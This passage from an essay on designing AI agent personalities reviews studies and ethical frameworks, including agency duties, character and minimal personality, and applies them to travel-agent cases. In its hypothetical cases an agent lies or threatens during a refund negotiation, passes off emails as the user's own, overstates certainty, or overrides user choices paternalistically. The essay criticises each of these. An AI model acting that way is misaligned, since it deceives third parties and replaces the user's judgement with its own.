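Ju and Aral (2025) tested the fit between an agent's personality and a person's in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2026. They gave 1,258 people in the United States a ten-item Big Five questionnaire and paired each with a GPT-4o agent. They prompted each agent to be high or low on each of the five traits at random, which made 32 possible personalities.

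Each pair had 40 minutes to make adverts for a real think tank's year-end report. Every ten seconds, the software prompted the agent to send a message, edit the text, choose an image, generate a new one or wait. Only the person could submit an advert. The researchers told participants only afterwards whether their partner was a human or an AI. The pairs made 7,266 adverts, and 1,168 other people rated the text, the image and how likely they were to click, each on a seven-point scale.

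The table shows the pairings that had a statistically significant effect. The first three rows give the largest effects on overall quality, in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings typically vary.

| Person high in | Agent set high in | Effect on the adverts |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Conscientiousness | Overall quality down 0.39 SD; worse text and images, fewer likely clicks |
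| Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | Overall quality down 0.29 SD; worse text |
| Neuroticism | Conscientiousness | Overall quality down 0.26 SD; fewer likely clicks |
| Openness | Agreeableness | Worse text |
| Agreeableness | Extraversion | Worse text |
| Agreeableness | Openness | Worse images |
| Extraversion | Extraversion | Better text |
| Openness | Conscientiousness | Better text |
| Conscientiousness | Conscientiousness or openness | Better text and images |

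Extraverts did better with extraverted agents, which looks like a benefit of similarity, but open people did better with conscientious agents and worse with agreeable ones. Neither matching nor complementing the user explains both results. On average across all users, extraverted agents improved the text and conscientious agents made it worse, which is a reason not to treat conscientiousness as a safe default for every job.

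The effects are smaller in practice than they look in the table. One SD was 1.47 points, so the largest effect is a little under 0.6 of a point on the seven-point scale. That effect also compares people at opposite ends of the extraversion scale. If switching from an agent low in conscientiousness to one high in it made no difference to the most introverted person's score, the same switch would lower the most extraverted person's score by 0.39 SD, by Ju and Aral's estimate. For two people a quarter of the scale apart, the effects of the switch would differ by only about 0.1 SD.

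Ju and Aral then ran 1,152 of the adverts on the social network X. An advert whose text was one SD better had a 7.0% higher click-through rate, and one whose image was one SD better cost 3.9% less per click. They multiplied 0.39 by 7.0% and concluded that pairing could change click-through rates by about 2.7%. This is a rough estimate at best, because the 0.39 refers to overall quality and the 7.0% to text alone. The field experiment linked advert quality to clicks, but it didn't directly test whether better pairings produced more clicks.

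The chat logs are more useful for designing an agent. A language model labelled the messages. In the three worst pairings, the agent pushed back slightly less and took direction slightly more than the same agent did when set low on the trait in that pairing. The analysis doesn't establish a cause, but the difference fits the idea that too much deference makes the work worse.

The people in those pairs may not have noticed the differences in quality that outside raters saw. They rated the teamwork on a 35-item survey, and no pairing had a statistically significant effect on their ratings after correction for the number of tests. The sample may have been too small to detect an effect. Even so, their ratings didn't reliably show the differences, which is a reason not to choose traits by user satisfaction alone.

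The fit argument is weakest in its second premise. Ju and Aral admit that nobody could fully have predicted which pairings would work. Their results come from one task, one 40-minute session and a model from 2024, so a designer can't assume that the pairings in the table would work for a travel agent. Every agent in the experiment also had a personality prompt, so the results can't show that a well-matched agent beats one with no personality text. Supporters can reply that companies test other product features without a theory to predict the outcome, and can do the same here. That is reasonable for a company with thousands of users, but someone who runs one agent for themselves can't run such tests.

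### Fit with the task

The same person may want different traits for different tasks. Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, gave 60 people a chatbot with eight sliders, each running from 1 to 5. The sliders controlled decency, profoundness, instability, vibrancy, engagement, neuroticism, serviceability and subservience. Earlier researchers had derived these dimensions from the language model GPT-3.

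Each participant had three conversations. One was about a stressful week of deadlines, which the researchers classed as informational. Another was about a nightmare in which a giant talking sandwich chased the participant through their old school. In the third, the participant had to lead a team with an idle member and a stubborn one. Participants set all eight sliders at the start and could move one after each of six exchanges.

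The researchers grouped the final settings by similarity and named the groups with ChatGPT's help.

| Conversation | Most common final profile | Share of participants | Traits set high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | High-Functioning Supportive Partner | 46.7% | Serviceability, decency, engagement, vibrancy, profoundness |
| Nightmare | Highly Capable Supportive Partner | 58.3% | Serviceability, profoundness, engagement, decency |
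| Team leadership | Stable Reliable Helper | 58.3% | Serviceability, decency |

In the deadlines conversation, another 38.3% chose a "Calm Reliable Assistant" that was high only in serviceability. So even when discussing their own stress, a large minority wanted little personality beyond usefulness.

The study is less clear about how people reached these settings. Most participants moved the sliders back and forth during the nightmare conversation, and nearly half kept them steady in the leadership one. The paper contradicts itself about the deadlines conversation. Its results classify 63.3% of participants as active experimenters, but its discussion describes most participants as setting the traits early and hardly changing them.

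Participants in a study by Jayasiriwardene and colleagues used sliders to adjust a chatbot's personality, and they trusted it more than they had trusted AI in general before the study (3.85 compared with 3.57 on a five-point scale). The study had no comparison group with a fixed personality, so the increase may show only that the chatbot was helpful. A quarter of the participants reported that moving the sliders had little effect.

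The researchers recommend guaranteeing engagement, decency and serviceability, and letting users adjust more disruptive traits such as neuroticism, instability and subservience. This is reasonable for a chatbot, but if an agent has a payment card, a subservience slider could control whether the agent objects to a bad purchase. A user who turned the slider up to get a politer tone might not realise that.

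### Partner or servant

Jayasiriwardene and colleagues interpret these profiles as social roles. They say people moved towards a partner in the deadlines and nightmare conversations, but chose a more servant-like helper in the leadership conversation. The researchers had expected a leadership task to call for a guide. They suggest that the preference may depend on how people see themselves in relation to others, or that the task itself may call for a servant.

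This is thin evidence that people want AI to be a servant, because none of the participants chose between a servant and a partner. The researchers inferred the roles from slider positions, and the "helper" differed from the "partner" largely in being less engaged and less profound.

One participant's comment suggests another reason for choosing a compliant helper. The chatbot had been harsh, which was affecting how the participant saw the team and their own ability to lead it. They then named decency, vibrancy and subservience as important for the task. A gentler adviser doesn't necessarily give better advice about the idle team member, though anyone in that position might want one.

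The servant and partner roles also each combine a manner with a way of responding to instructions. A servant is polite and unobtrusive and does as it is told, while a partner is familiar and talkative and objects when it disagrees. A designer can separate these qualities, as people in many jobs already do. A good secretary, for example, may be formal and discreet but still point out that a meeting falls on a public holiday.

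### The duties of someone who acts for another

The law has long experience with people who act for others, such as lawyers, brokers and human travel agents. In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a standard summary of the law in the United States, sets out the agent's duties. Four of them are useful for designing a personality:

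- **Loyalty** means acting for the principal's benefit, for example by not taking a secret commission from an airline.
- **Care** means working with the competence and diligence that are normal for the job, such as checking the date before booking.
- **Candour** means passing on facts that the principal would want to know, such as that a fare is non-refundable.
- **Obedience within limits** means staying within the authority the principal has given and following lawful instructions.

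The argument from these duties goes as follows:

1. A user relies on an AI agent to act in their place, often without watching.
2. When people take on that position, they owe the duties above, because the person relying on them can't check everything.
3. Designers should therefore give AI agents the tendencies that a person would need to fulfil those duties.

In the cancelled-trip example, this argument gives more definite guidance than "be conscientious." A legal agent has authority to do something if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it. A general taste for bold action doesn't provide that authority. If the user has told the agent to protect client meetings at any cost, the agent probably has authority to buy the seat. If the user has always refused non-refundable fares, it doesn't.

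A designer can use the duties as a standard even though software can't owe them. Software has no money to pay damages, and the law treats it as a tool of the people who use it, but the companies that build and run the agent can be held responsible for its failures.

Deciding whom the agent should be loyal to is a harder problem. Under the Model Spec, a developer's instructions, which users may not be aware of, outrank the user's. For example, a travel company could tell its agent to offer partner hotels first. The law offers a partial answer by allowing a principal to consent to a conflict of interest after learning about it. An agent that favours partner hotels should therefore tell the user so before they choose, even if its system prompt gives it a loyal personality.

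The duties an agent owes its user are almost entirely about conduct, so a curt agent can still be loyal and a charming one can breach them by overcharging. These duties give a designer strong reasons to make an agent candid and diligent, but no reason to prefer a dry sense of humour to a sunny one.

### A good character

Duties and instructions can't cover everything that happens in an inbox. The argument from character starts there:

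1. An agent will meet situations that its designers did not foresee.
2. Good values and judgement carry over to new situations better than a list of narrow rules does.
3. Designers should therefore choose traits that belong to a good character, such as honesty and care for others.

Anthropic generally prefers cultivating values and judgement to imposing strict rules, and it explains its reasons to the model in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. To show how a rule can backfire, it gives the example of a model that learns always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their feelings, even when this isn't in the person's interest. The model might generalise from this that it is a system that puts protecting itself before helping people. Anthropic still keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons.

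The second premise has some experimental support. Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude on ethical advice also improved its conduct when using tools. But traits can also spread in unwanted ways, as ChatGPT's references to goblins did, so developers who train for character need to check what else the model has learned.

Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec, which consists of principles and rules of action, with Claude's constitution, which emphasises character and virtue. He thinks the October revision widened the gap. OpenAI removed passages about kindness, curiosity and loving humanity as part of retiring its style guidance, and Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity isn't a matter of style.

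For an agent, this criticism is fair. A user can reasonably switch off warm phrasing, which is a matter of manner, but concern for the person receiving an email is part of the agent's conduct because it affects what the agent is willing to write. OpenAI hasn't dropped the idea completely, since one of its five values is care, which includes attention to the circumstances of everyone affected.

The main danger of relying on character is paternalism. A model with firm ideas about what is good for people may replace their judgement with its own, and users can't easily predict what it will do. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Another concern is whether a company in San Francisco should choose the character of an agent that writes to people all over the world.

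Anthropic addresses the first worry by making respect for people's choices part of the character. Under its constitution, Claude can voice concerns when it disagrees with how a user wants something done, but should then respect the user's wishes. OpenAI's policy on the angry email is nearly the same. The two companies start from different theories but largely agree about ordinary mistakes, which suggests that a designer can adopt "warn, then comply" without first deciding between rules and virtues. Their agreement does not settle who should choose the character.

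### As little personality as possible

The last argument is for leaving things out:

1. A name, a face and a friendly voice encourage people to treat software as a person and to trust it more than they should.
2. An agent can book a flight without any of them.
3. Designers should therefore add no more personality than the task requires.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, made an early case for this kind of restraint in a debate with Pattie Maes of MIT, published in 1997 as *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents*. Shneiderman wanted interfaces that people could understand, predict and control, so that they would feel responsible for the results. He objected to software that posed as a human helper. Maes defended software agents, arguing that people were too busy to control every step themselves, but she agreed that agents didn't need to look or act like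 people.

Jayasiriwardene and colleagues share some of this concern, though they generally favour adjustable personalities. They argue that human-like qualities increase engagement and trust but also encourage misplaced trust. They recommend making a system's "bot-ness" explicit and limiting strong social cues in sensitive contexts.

The argument is flawed because an agent can't avoid having a personality. Users will attribute one to it anyway, as Völkel stressed, and they may find a very terse agent rude. Removing the personality text doesn't make an agent neutral either, since Garg and colleagues' baseline agent behaved much like Decision Builder.

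Someone who favours minimal personality can ask designers to leave out whatever serves no purpose, such as a cartoon face or expressions of affection. That is a good default for an agent's manner, at least until a user asks for something livelier. It doesn't help with conduct, because every agent with a payment card has some tendency to ask or not to ask before spending. If the designer doesn't specify that tendency in the profile, the agent will follow the model's default.

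### A ruthless negotiator

Suppose the cancelled trip leaves the user with a non-refundable £240 booking at a small family-run guesthouse. The user tells the agent, "Be ruthless. Get all of it back." The agent would be ruthless if it refused the first three offers, claimed there had been a death in the family, or threatened to post false reviews.

The preference argument permits all of them if the user wants them, because it doesn't count the preferences of third parties such as the guesthouse owner. A designer could count everyone's preferences, but that would be a different argument. The fit argument doesn't rule out the lie about a death either, if the lie works. It only considers whether a ruthless agent suits the user, which it might if they give in too easily, and might not if they stay at the guesthouse every month.

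The duty of loyalty requires the agent to press for a good result and not reveal that the user would settle for £120. The duty of obedience covers only lawful instructions, and a human agent who commits fraud for a principal is personally liable. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a statement about what a client would accept as a settlement doesn't normally count as a statement of fact, so a lawyer could say "We couldn't take less than £200" when bargaining, but couldn't make up a funeral.

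Anthropic's constitution is probably stricter. It asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests, and elsewhere it discourages even white lies. An agent with this character would probably decline to name a minimum rather than bluff about £200. Duty and character conflict over this tactic, and the choice between them could cost the user money.

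The minimal approach removes the menacing tone, which the task doesn't need. An agent can ask for £240, turn down £100 and ask again in perfectly polite sentences. The designer could replace the word "ruthless" with this:

> Ask for the full £240 first. Don't reveal what the user would accept. Check with the user before accepting less than £200. State only what you have evidence for, and make no threats.

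These lines all concern conduct, and they would work with a chatty or formal voice. They also provide most of what the user asked for. The word "ruthless" would not specify which of the three tactics the user meant.

### An agent that never questions a purchase

Another user is tired of confirmations and writes, "Never question anything I buy." The preference is explicit and the money is the user's own, so the case for deference is about as strong as it can be. If they order a £12 phone cable, the agent should buy it, which is consistent with all five arguments.

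They differ when the agent knows something the user doesn't. Suppose the same cable arrived on Tuesday. In agency law, a principal can give an agent broad authority in advance so that the agent doesn't need to ask permission, but the duty to pass on important facts is separate. The agent could buy the cable and add, "You already have one from Tuesday. You can return this one until the 30th." The user may find even that irritating, but it leaves the decision with them.

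A purchase that can't be reversed is a harder case, because information that arrives afterwards is useless. Suppose the user asks the agent to order a £1,900 camera from a site that shows several signs of being a scam. The preference argument is weaker here than it looks, because the user probably wasn't thinking about fraud when they asked for silence about their choices. The fit argument gives a similar answer, since it favours an agent that stays silent when buying cheap, returnable goods but asks before buying expensive ones that can't be returned. Even the minimal approach allows a warning, since an agent doesn't need a personality to give one.

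The character argument is hardest to apply in a case that involves no fraud. Suppose the user makes eleven expensive purchases between two and four in the morning, all from reputable shops. A caring friend might say something, but the same comment might seem intrusive from a stranger with access to the user's payment card, and an agent is partly like both. Respect for the user's choices conflicts here with concern for their welfare, and neither a list of virtues nor a preference questionnaire can settle how much each should count.

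The designer can at least let the user decide in advance, by having the agent state its exceptions when it answers the original request: "I'll buy anything up to £150 without asking, but I'll still check with you if the seller looks fraudulent or the payment can't be reversed." Most users would probably accept this. If a user rejects the exceptions as well, preference and obedience are reasons to buy the camera, while care and good character are reasons to send one more message first. The agent should send the message, since it takes the user only a few seconds to answer and could save them £1,900, and buy the camera if the user still says yes.

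## Naturalness in text, voice and body

Once a designer has chosen a trait, the agent has to express it in ways people can read, hear or see. A joke that works in a chat window may grate when it is spoken aloud, or when it comes from a robot standing too close. Designers often call the aim "naturalness", but the word can mean several things.

In *What is Naturalness?*, Pandey, Le Maguer and Harte (2025) discuss this problem for synthetic voices. Developers routinely test these voices for naturalness, but critics call the concept "nebulous" because listeners interpret it differently. Pandey and colleagues agree that sounding human is a worthwhile aim, but they argue that naturalness also means being appropriate.

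That suggests defining an agent's expression as natural when it fits the situation and what the agent can do. Suppose the agent in the cancelled-trip example phones the user with ten minutes left to buy the last seat, and chats about the weather in Oslo in a perfectly human voice before mentioning the flight. The call would be human-like but not natural. It would be more natural for the agent to give the price and refund terms straight away, even in a flat, obviously synthetic voice.

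Naturalness also differs from likeability. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2025) reported a study in which listeners correctly identified human voices 86% of the time but AI voices only 55% of the time. They still found the human voices more attractive overall, so an AI voice can often pass for human without being liked as much as a human one. An agent can also be natural without being likeable, as when it bluntly tells the user that a fare is non-refundable.

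Designers often neglect the part of the definition about what the agent can do. *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?* (Ashok, Babel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies of social robots that run on language models. Nine of the ten prompts described the robot's identity, and about half included instructions for handling uncertainty or failure. None specified the limits of the robot's body, senses or knowledge, or had the robot tell users that a language model was producing its words. Without those limits in its prompt, a robot may well claim to see something it has no camera for. The travel agent would make the same mistake if it said "I'll keep an eye on that fare" when its software stops running at the end of the call.

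### Extraversion in three channels

Extraversion is the easiest trait to follow across text, voice and body because people show it openly. For each channel, the table lists its usual signs and a problem they could cause for an agent.

| Channel | More extraverted | Less extraverted | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Longer replies, more "you", more words of certainty | Shorter replies, more tentative words | Sounds surer than the evidence allows |
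| Voice | Louder and faster, with wider swings in pitch | Quieter, slower and more even | The user misses the price |
| Body | Eye contact, broad smiles, wide and fast gestures, leaning forward | Averted gaze, small and slow gestures, leaning back | Crowds people or knocks things over |

In text, the trait depends on word choice as well as length. In *Exploring Robot Personality Traits and Their Influence on User Affect and Experience*, Zhang, Kovacs and colleagues (2025) gave a restaurant robot several personalities. The baseline version was grateful to contribute to "the smooth operation of this restaurant". The extraverted version was "super grateful for the amazing people I meet every day!"

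Timing also matters in speech. A two-second delay that a reader would rarely notice before a message appears can sound like doubt on the phone. An agent waiting for a fare search may seem reluctant, whatever personality its profile specifies, unless it mentions that it is searching.

A robot's body also takes up space. *Designing Empathetic Companions* (2025) cites evidence that changing a robot's extraversion can affect the distance between it and the people around it. Here manner and conduct are hard to separate, because how fast a robot approaches someone is part of its style and also something it does to them. (The same is true of an automated car's driving style.)

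Han, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate Behaviors for Embodied Virtual Agents Based on Personality Traits?*, had a language model express extraversion through text, voice and body at once. For each turn, the model wrote a line of dialogue and chose from a list of 29 actions, such as "Smile Broadly", "Gesture Narrowly" and "Fast Pace". Other software then made an animated man speak the line and perform the actions. The model played an extravert and an introvert in two situations, ten times each. One was a friendly chat with ice-breaking questions, and the other was a dispute in which the character wanted a refund from a seller.

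The extravert averaged 91 words per turn in the chat, compared with 56 for the introvert. It also gestured more widely and spoke faster and louder. This shows that the model can reproduce the behavior people expect of extraverts, but the researchers had made that fairly easy by basing the list of actions on studies of extraverts and introverts.

The personalities were less distinct in the dispute than in the chat. In the chat, a program that detects personality from text classed 97.5% of the extravert's lines and 50% of the introvert's as extraverted. In the dispute, it could not reliably tell the two apart. The researchers suggest that pursuing a goal suppresses the expression of personality. If so, a personality that a designer tunes using small talk may largely disappear when the agent argues with an airline.

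Thirty people then watched videos of the characters and rated the extravert as clearly more extraverted. When asked what had influenced them, about 60% named the words over the face, body and voice. But people don't always know what influenced them, and the researchers did not test the channels separately.

One difference in the text should worry the designer of an acting agent. The extravert used about twice as many words of certainty as the introvert in the dispute, and about five times as many in the chat. An extraverted travel agent might therefore write "You'll definitely get your money back" when the refund terms say "may". The designer can ask for energy and warmth and leave this part of the trait out:

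> Be lively and talk to the user directly. Don't let that change how sure you sound. If a refund is possible but not certain, say it's "possible".

### When the cues disagree

Isbister and Nass (2000) tested how people respond when a character's words and body language express different personalities. Their extraverted on-screen characters used confident, friendly wording and expansive body language. The introverted ones asked more questions, used weaker phrasing and moved less. Some characters combined the words of one type with the body language of the other. People recognised the personality cues and preferred the consistent characters.

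Nass and Lee (2001), in *Does computer-synthesized speech manifest personality?*, found the same preference for consistency between voice and text. On shopping websites, people preferred an extraverted voice for extraverted text and an introverted voice for introverted text, even though the speech was obviously synthetic and the voice's personality had no bearing on the goods.

Agents risk giving mixed cues because different programs often produce their words, voice and face. In *Human or machine?*, the Max Planck Society reports that how human a voice sounds depends on the meaning and structure of the sentence as well as the voice's melody and sound quality. A designer therefore can't assume that a voice that works for one test sentence will suit everything the agent says.

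More recently, in *PACE*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) worked with Ameca, a humanoid robot with an expressive face. Ameca interviewed each of 25 people for about four and a half minutes, asking questions such as what they could not tolerate in a teammate. A language model turned the answers into a profile of the person's traits, values and likely reactions, and the robot adopted that profile as its personality. Each person then planned an event such as an academic conference, spending ten minutes with this version of the robot and ten with a generic, polite assistant in the same body.

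On five-point scales, people rated the personalised robot higher than the generic one for consistency (4.32 against 3.35), trust (4.18 against 3.52) and how human it seemed (4.05 against 3.28). They often complained that the generic robot felt "disconnected" because its face was wildly enthusiastic whatever the conversation was about.

These complaints fit the older findings on mismatched cues, but the comparison can't show whether the personalised robot was rated higher for its better-suited expressions, its information about the user or its similarity to the user's personality. Ameca's software could also stop listening while the robot spoke, to keep it from transcribing its own voice, and a profile can't fix that. A robot that can't hear an interruption should keep its turns short, even if its profile makes it talkative.

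### Similar or opposite

Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether people prefer a machine with a personality like their own. Nass and Lee found that extraverts preferred an extraverted voice and introverts an introverted one. They also preferred the book reviews that the matching voice read out. Isbister and Nass expected the same result for on-screen characters, but people tended to prefer the character whose personality was the opposite of theirs.

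Experiments with robots conflict in the same way. *Robots with Attitudes* (Becker, Ahrens and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which matching a robot's gaze to the user's personality increased motivation. In an earlier experiment with Sony's robot dog AIBO, people enjoyed the robot more when its personality was the opposite of their own.

The tasks, machines and cues all differed, so both effects may be real in their own settings, though they may also be small. Völkel found that users' personalities had minimal effects on the personality they wanted in a conversational agent. Ju and Aral's experiment with adverts didn't favour either rule. A designer with no data on a particular task has little reason to start by matching the user's personality, and better reason to make the agent's own cues consistent with each other.

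### What robots with language models have shown

In *M2HRI*, Hasan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested which traits people can recognise in a robot. They filmed a person talking with two small NAO humanoids that ran on GPT-4o-mini. In each video, the robots were at opposite ends of the scale for one Big Five trait. A different group of 15 people watched each video online.

Fourteen of the 15 people who watched the extraversion video identified the more extraverted robot, but they rated the conversation only 3.40 out of 5 for engagement, which was not reliably above the midpoint. The neuroticism video, in which the robots reacted to the loss of a pet, scored 4.33. Making a trait obvious does not necessarily make an agent more pleasant to deal with.

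Conscientiousness was the hardest trait to recognise. Ten of the 15 viewers identified the more conscientious robot, and the group's rating of how clearly the two robots differed was close to neutral. Hasan and colleagues explain that this trait shows mainly in how someone pursues goals over time, whereas these robots only discussed whether to study for an exam or go to a party. People choosing an agent to handle their money probably care most about conscientiousness, but they are less likely to notice it in a short conversation than any other trait.

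The same researchers compared robots with and without long-term memory. Remembering details such as a person's favourite food raised ratings of the robots' awareness of preferences by about 2.7 points on a five-point scale, but raised naturalness ratings by only about one point. The robots without long-term memory could still follow the current conversation, and they seemed more impersonal than broken. Remembering the user therefore helps, but an agent can respond naturally to a new user.

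Becker and colleagues had 63 participants each play 12 rounds of a drawing game in person with NICO, a child-sized humanoid robot. In each round, the participant had 30 seconds to sketch an object and scored a point if NICO guessed it. For about half of the participants, NICO was encouraging and gave a thumbs-up when it guessed correctly. For the rest, it made snide remarks, and it put its hand to its face after a wrong guess.

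People liked the agreeable robot much more than the rude one, rating it 3.80 out of 5 compared with 2.48. They also felt somewhat safer with it. But their motivation did not differ significantly between the two robots, and neither did their scores, which averaged 6.60 with the agreeable robot and 6.39 with the rude one.

People who found the robot more agreeable nevertheless tended to score higher, which the paper takes to suggest that agreeableness can improve performance. But the score was the number of drawings NICO guessed correctly, so people could easily have found the robot more agreeable because it guessed more of their drawings.

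How NICO worked matters more for agent design. A separate neural network generated the final guess from the drawing, while the language model handled the conversation, so the personality could make the robot ruder without making its final guesses worse. An AI travel agent could similarly use fixed software to check the refund terms and a language model to explain them in whatever voice the user likes.

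### How much personality is enough

Most of these experiments compared extremes, such as very agreeable with very disagreeable. *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2026) added a middle level. In the study, 150 adults in the United States planned a one-day trip to New York with a text chatbot based on GPT-4o. Participants had ten minutes for seven steps, from choosing a neighbourhood to producing a timed itinerary.

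The researchers made three versions of the chatbot, with all five traits set low in one, medium in another and high in the third, counting neuroticism in reverse as emotional stability. For each trait, the prompt described the chatbot's disposition and gave instructions about style, such as tone and punctuation. Fifty people used each version and then rated the chatbot on six measures. The table gives medians for likeability and averages for the rest.

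| Measure | Scale | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 1–5 | 3.88 | 4.31 | 3.82 |
| Likeability | 1–5 | 4.00 | 4.80 | 4.30 |
| Human-likeness | 1–5 | 2.82 | 3.48 | 3.06 |
| Enjoyment | 1–7 | 4.93 | 5.67 | 5.43 |
| Intention to adopt | 1–7 | 4.31 | 5.26 | 4.58 |
| Trust | 1–7 | 5.30 | 5.79 | 5.52 |

The medium version scored highest on all six measures. It significantly outperformed the low version on every measure, but it significantly outperformed the high version only on intelligence and likeability. Its leads over the high version on enjoyment, human-likeness, intention to adopt and trust could be due to chance. The evidence is therefore weaker than the paper's abstract suggests when it reports that medium significantly outperformed both extremes.

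The comments suggest why the high version did somewhat worse. One participant called its personality "exhausting" and compared it to a teenage cheerleader, although another found it great and relatable. People often described the low version as flat.

But low Big Five scores can still describe a strong personality. Someone very low in agreeableness is unpleasant, and someone very low in conscientiousness is careless. The low chatbot's settings described an unfriendly, disorganised and unstable helper, so it isn't surprising that people preferred the medium one. The study had no version without personality text. It also changed all five traits together, so we can't tell which of them made the high version tiring, and it didn't measure naturalness separately. Fewer people finished all seven steps with the medium version (41) than with the low (44) or high (45) version.

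Rahman and Desai also tested whether people preferred a chatbot like themselves. They calculated an alignment score from the distance between the person's five trait scores, P, and the chatbot's settings, C, which were 1, 3 or 5:

alignment = 1 − √(Σ(P − C)²) ÷ √80

The largest possible distance is √80, so the score runs from 0 for complete opposites to 1 for a perfect match. People with higher alignment gave higher ratings on all six measures, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.30.

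This is weaker evidence for similarity than it seems, because the medium chatbot was the closest match to the average participant. A person with the sample's average trait scores would have an alignment of 0.80 with the medium version, 0.62 with the high one and 0.34 with the low one. High alignment therefore mostly meant that a person had used the medium chatbot. Once the researchers accounted for the version, alignment explained only another 2.5% of the variation in trust, and less for the other ratings they list.

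A moderate level is still a sensible starting point for a travel agent, since it did at least as well as the extremes on every rating, though users may find it hard to notice. Ashok and colleagues held three discussion groups on robot personality with 27 experts in human–robot interaction, and two of the groups said that people miss subtle cues. Missing these cues matters little if the aim is a comfortable conversation, but more if users need to tell two agents apart.

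To find out whether a particular level is natural, a designer should ask directly whether it fits. In *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 250 participants watched a Pepper robot gesture while it spoke and rated each gesture separately for expressiveness, relevance and fluidity. A sweeping wave can be expressive and fluid but irrelevant to an apology. For the travel agent, the designer could similarly ask separate questions about whether a message suited the moment, whether it promised anything the agent couldn't do, and whether the user liked it.

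### Writing to strangers in the user's name

Suppose the travel agent has found a quick, dry manner that its user enjoys, including jokes about airlines. The user has also given it standing permission to warn clients about delays. The user is due to fly to Oslo to see a client who has met them once and has flown in six colleagues for the meeting. When the airline cancels the flight, the agent emails the client from the user's account: "Our friends at the airline have struck again. Might be fashionably late tomorrow!"

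The joke was natural in the agent's conversation with the user, but it doesn't fit a message to the client, who will also take it as the user's joke. The agent's own personality is therefore wrong for the message.

Alternatively, an agent can imitate the user. With enough old emails, a language model can copy someone's greetings, sentence length and favourite phrases. But it might still make decisions that person wouldn't, such as promising a customer a discount. When Li, Cao and colleagues gave their personalised profiles a Big Five questionnaire, the results correlated at 0.94 with the participants' own. In a game where each player chose whether to cooperate, the profiles made the same choice as the person 84% of the time, while the generic assistant did so 88% of the time. The difference could easily be chance, but the profile gave no advantage on that decision.

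Imitation also affects what the recipient believes. If the client receives a warm, slightly clumsy apology in the user's usual style, they will probably assume that the user took a few minutes to write it. That effort may matter more to them than the information about the flight, and they would be wrong about who made it even if every sentence in the email were true. In expert discussions that Ashok and colleagues held, one group raised a similar concern about using a real person's persona without being open about it.

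There are good reasons not to make the agent identify itself every time. Secretaries have long drafted letters for other people to sign, and few recipients feel deceived. Someone writing in their third language may depend on an agent to sound as competent as they are, and a label on every email could make readers take the writer less seriously.

The argument works because the person who signs the letter has read it and takes responsibility for it. The same test can settle most cases for an agent. If the user has read and approved the message, it is the user's message. It should be in the user's voice, and it doesn't usually need a label. If the user hasn't seen it, the agent should write in a plain, polite voice and tell the recipient who is writing:

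> This is Dana's AI assistant. The airline has cancelled Dana's flight to Oslo tomorrow, so Dana may be late. Dana hasn't seen this message yet. I'll write again when there is a new arrival time.

This is less charming than an email in Dana's own style, but more useful to the client. They now know that Dana hasn't agreed to anything yet, and that they should phone if the matter is urgent.

The user's approval is not always enough. A user might approve a letter of condolence after a two-second glance, or ask the agent to keep up a friendship by email for months. Recipients value such messages largely for the personal attention, so quick approval is weak grounds for letting them believe they have it. The agent could ask the user for a memory or a sentence of their own to include, but it should not invent either. If the recipient asks whether a person wrote the message, the agent should answer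 truthfully, even if the user would prefer it to stay in character.

The designer can turn most of this into lines for the operating rules, where a change of voice won't delete them:

> Write to other people in the user's style only when the user will read the message before it goes out. In any other message, say that you are the user's AI assistant. Don't mention feelings, memories or events that the user hasn't told you about. Don't carry over jokes or private details from your conversations with the user.

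## Trust in the agent and whether it is deserved

The client in Oslo has to judge Dana's agent from one email. Dana can watch the agent for months but still has to decide how much to delegate to it, and a pleasant manner may influence that decision as much as the agent's record does.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, distinct from reliance, which is behaviour such as following the agent's advice or letting it act without checking. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) follows Lee and See, who describe trust as linking people's beliefs about an automated system to their intention to rely on it.

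Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, cite a well-known model in which trust depends on how people perceive someone's ability, benevolence and integrity. An agent is trustworthy if it actually has the equivalent qualities. For an agent that books travel, ability means getting the refund terms right, benevolence means looking for the fare that suits the user best, and integrity means doing only what the user has authorised.

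Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable the agent is. A user with calibrated trust checks an unreliable agent often and a reliable one rarely. Users who trust an agent too much miss its mistakes, and those who trust it too little waste the time it was meant to save.

A personality can raise trust without making the agent more trustworthy. Suppose four travel agents make 100 bookings each. Two are careful and each get the refund terms wrong 5 times, while the other two are careless and each get them wrong 20 times. One agent in each pair is plain and the other is charming. Users leave 40% of the plain agents' bookings unchecked and 80% of the charming agents', and they catch every mistake in the bookings they check. On average, they would miss 2 mistakes by the careful plain agent, 4 by the careful charming one, 8 by the careless plain one and 16 by the careless charming one.

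| | Plain (40% unchecked) | Charming (80% unchecked) |
|---|---|---|
| Careful agent (5 mistakes) | 2 | 4 |
| Careless agent (20 mistakes) | 8 | 16 |

Charm doubles the number of mistakes users miss, although it doesn't change the agent's work. With the careful agent, this may be a reasonable trade-off, since the user misses two more mistakes but makes 40 fewer checks. With the careless agent, the user also makes 40 fewer checks but misses eight more mistakes. These users don't have calibrated trust in either case, because they respond to the agent's manner and check the careless agent no more often than the careful one.

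Trusting an agent's answers is different from trusting its actions, because an agent can be right about a fare's terms and still buy a ticket the user didn't want.

### Warmth and the flood budget

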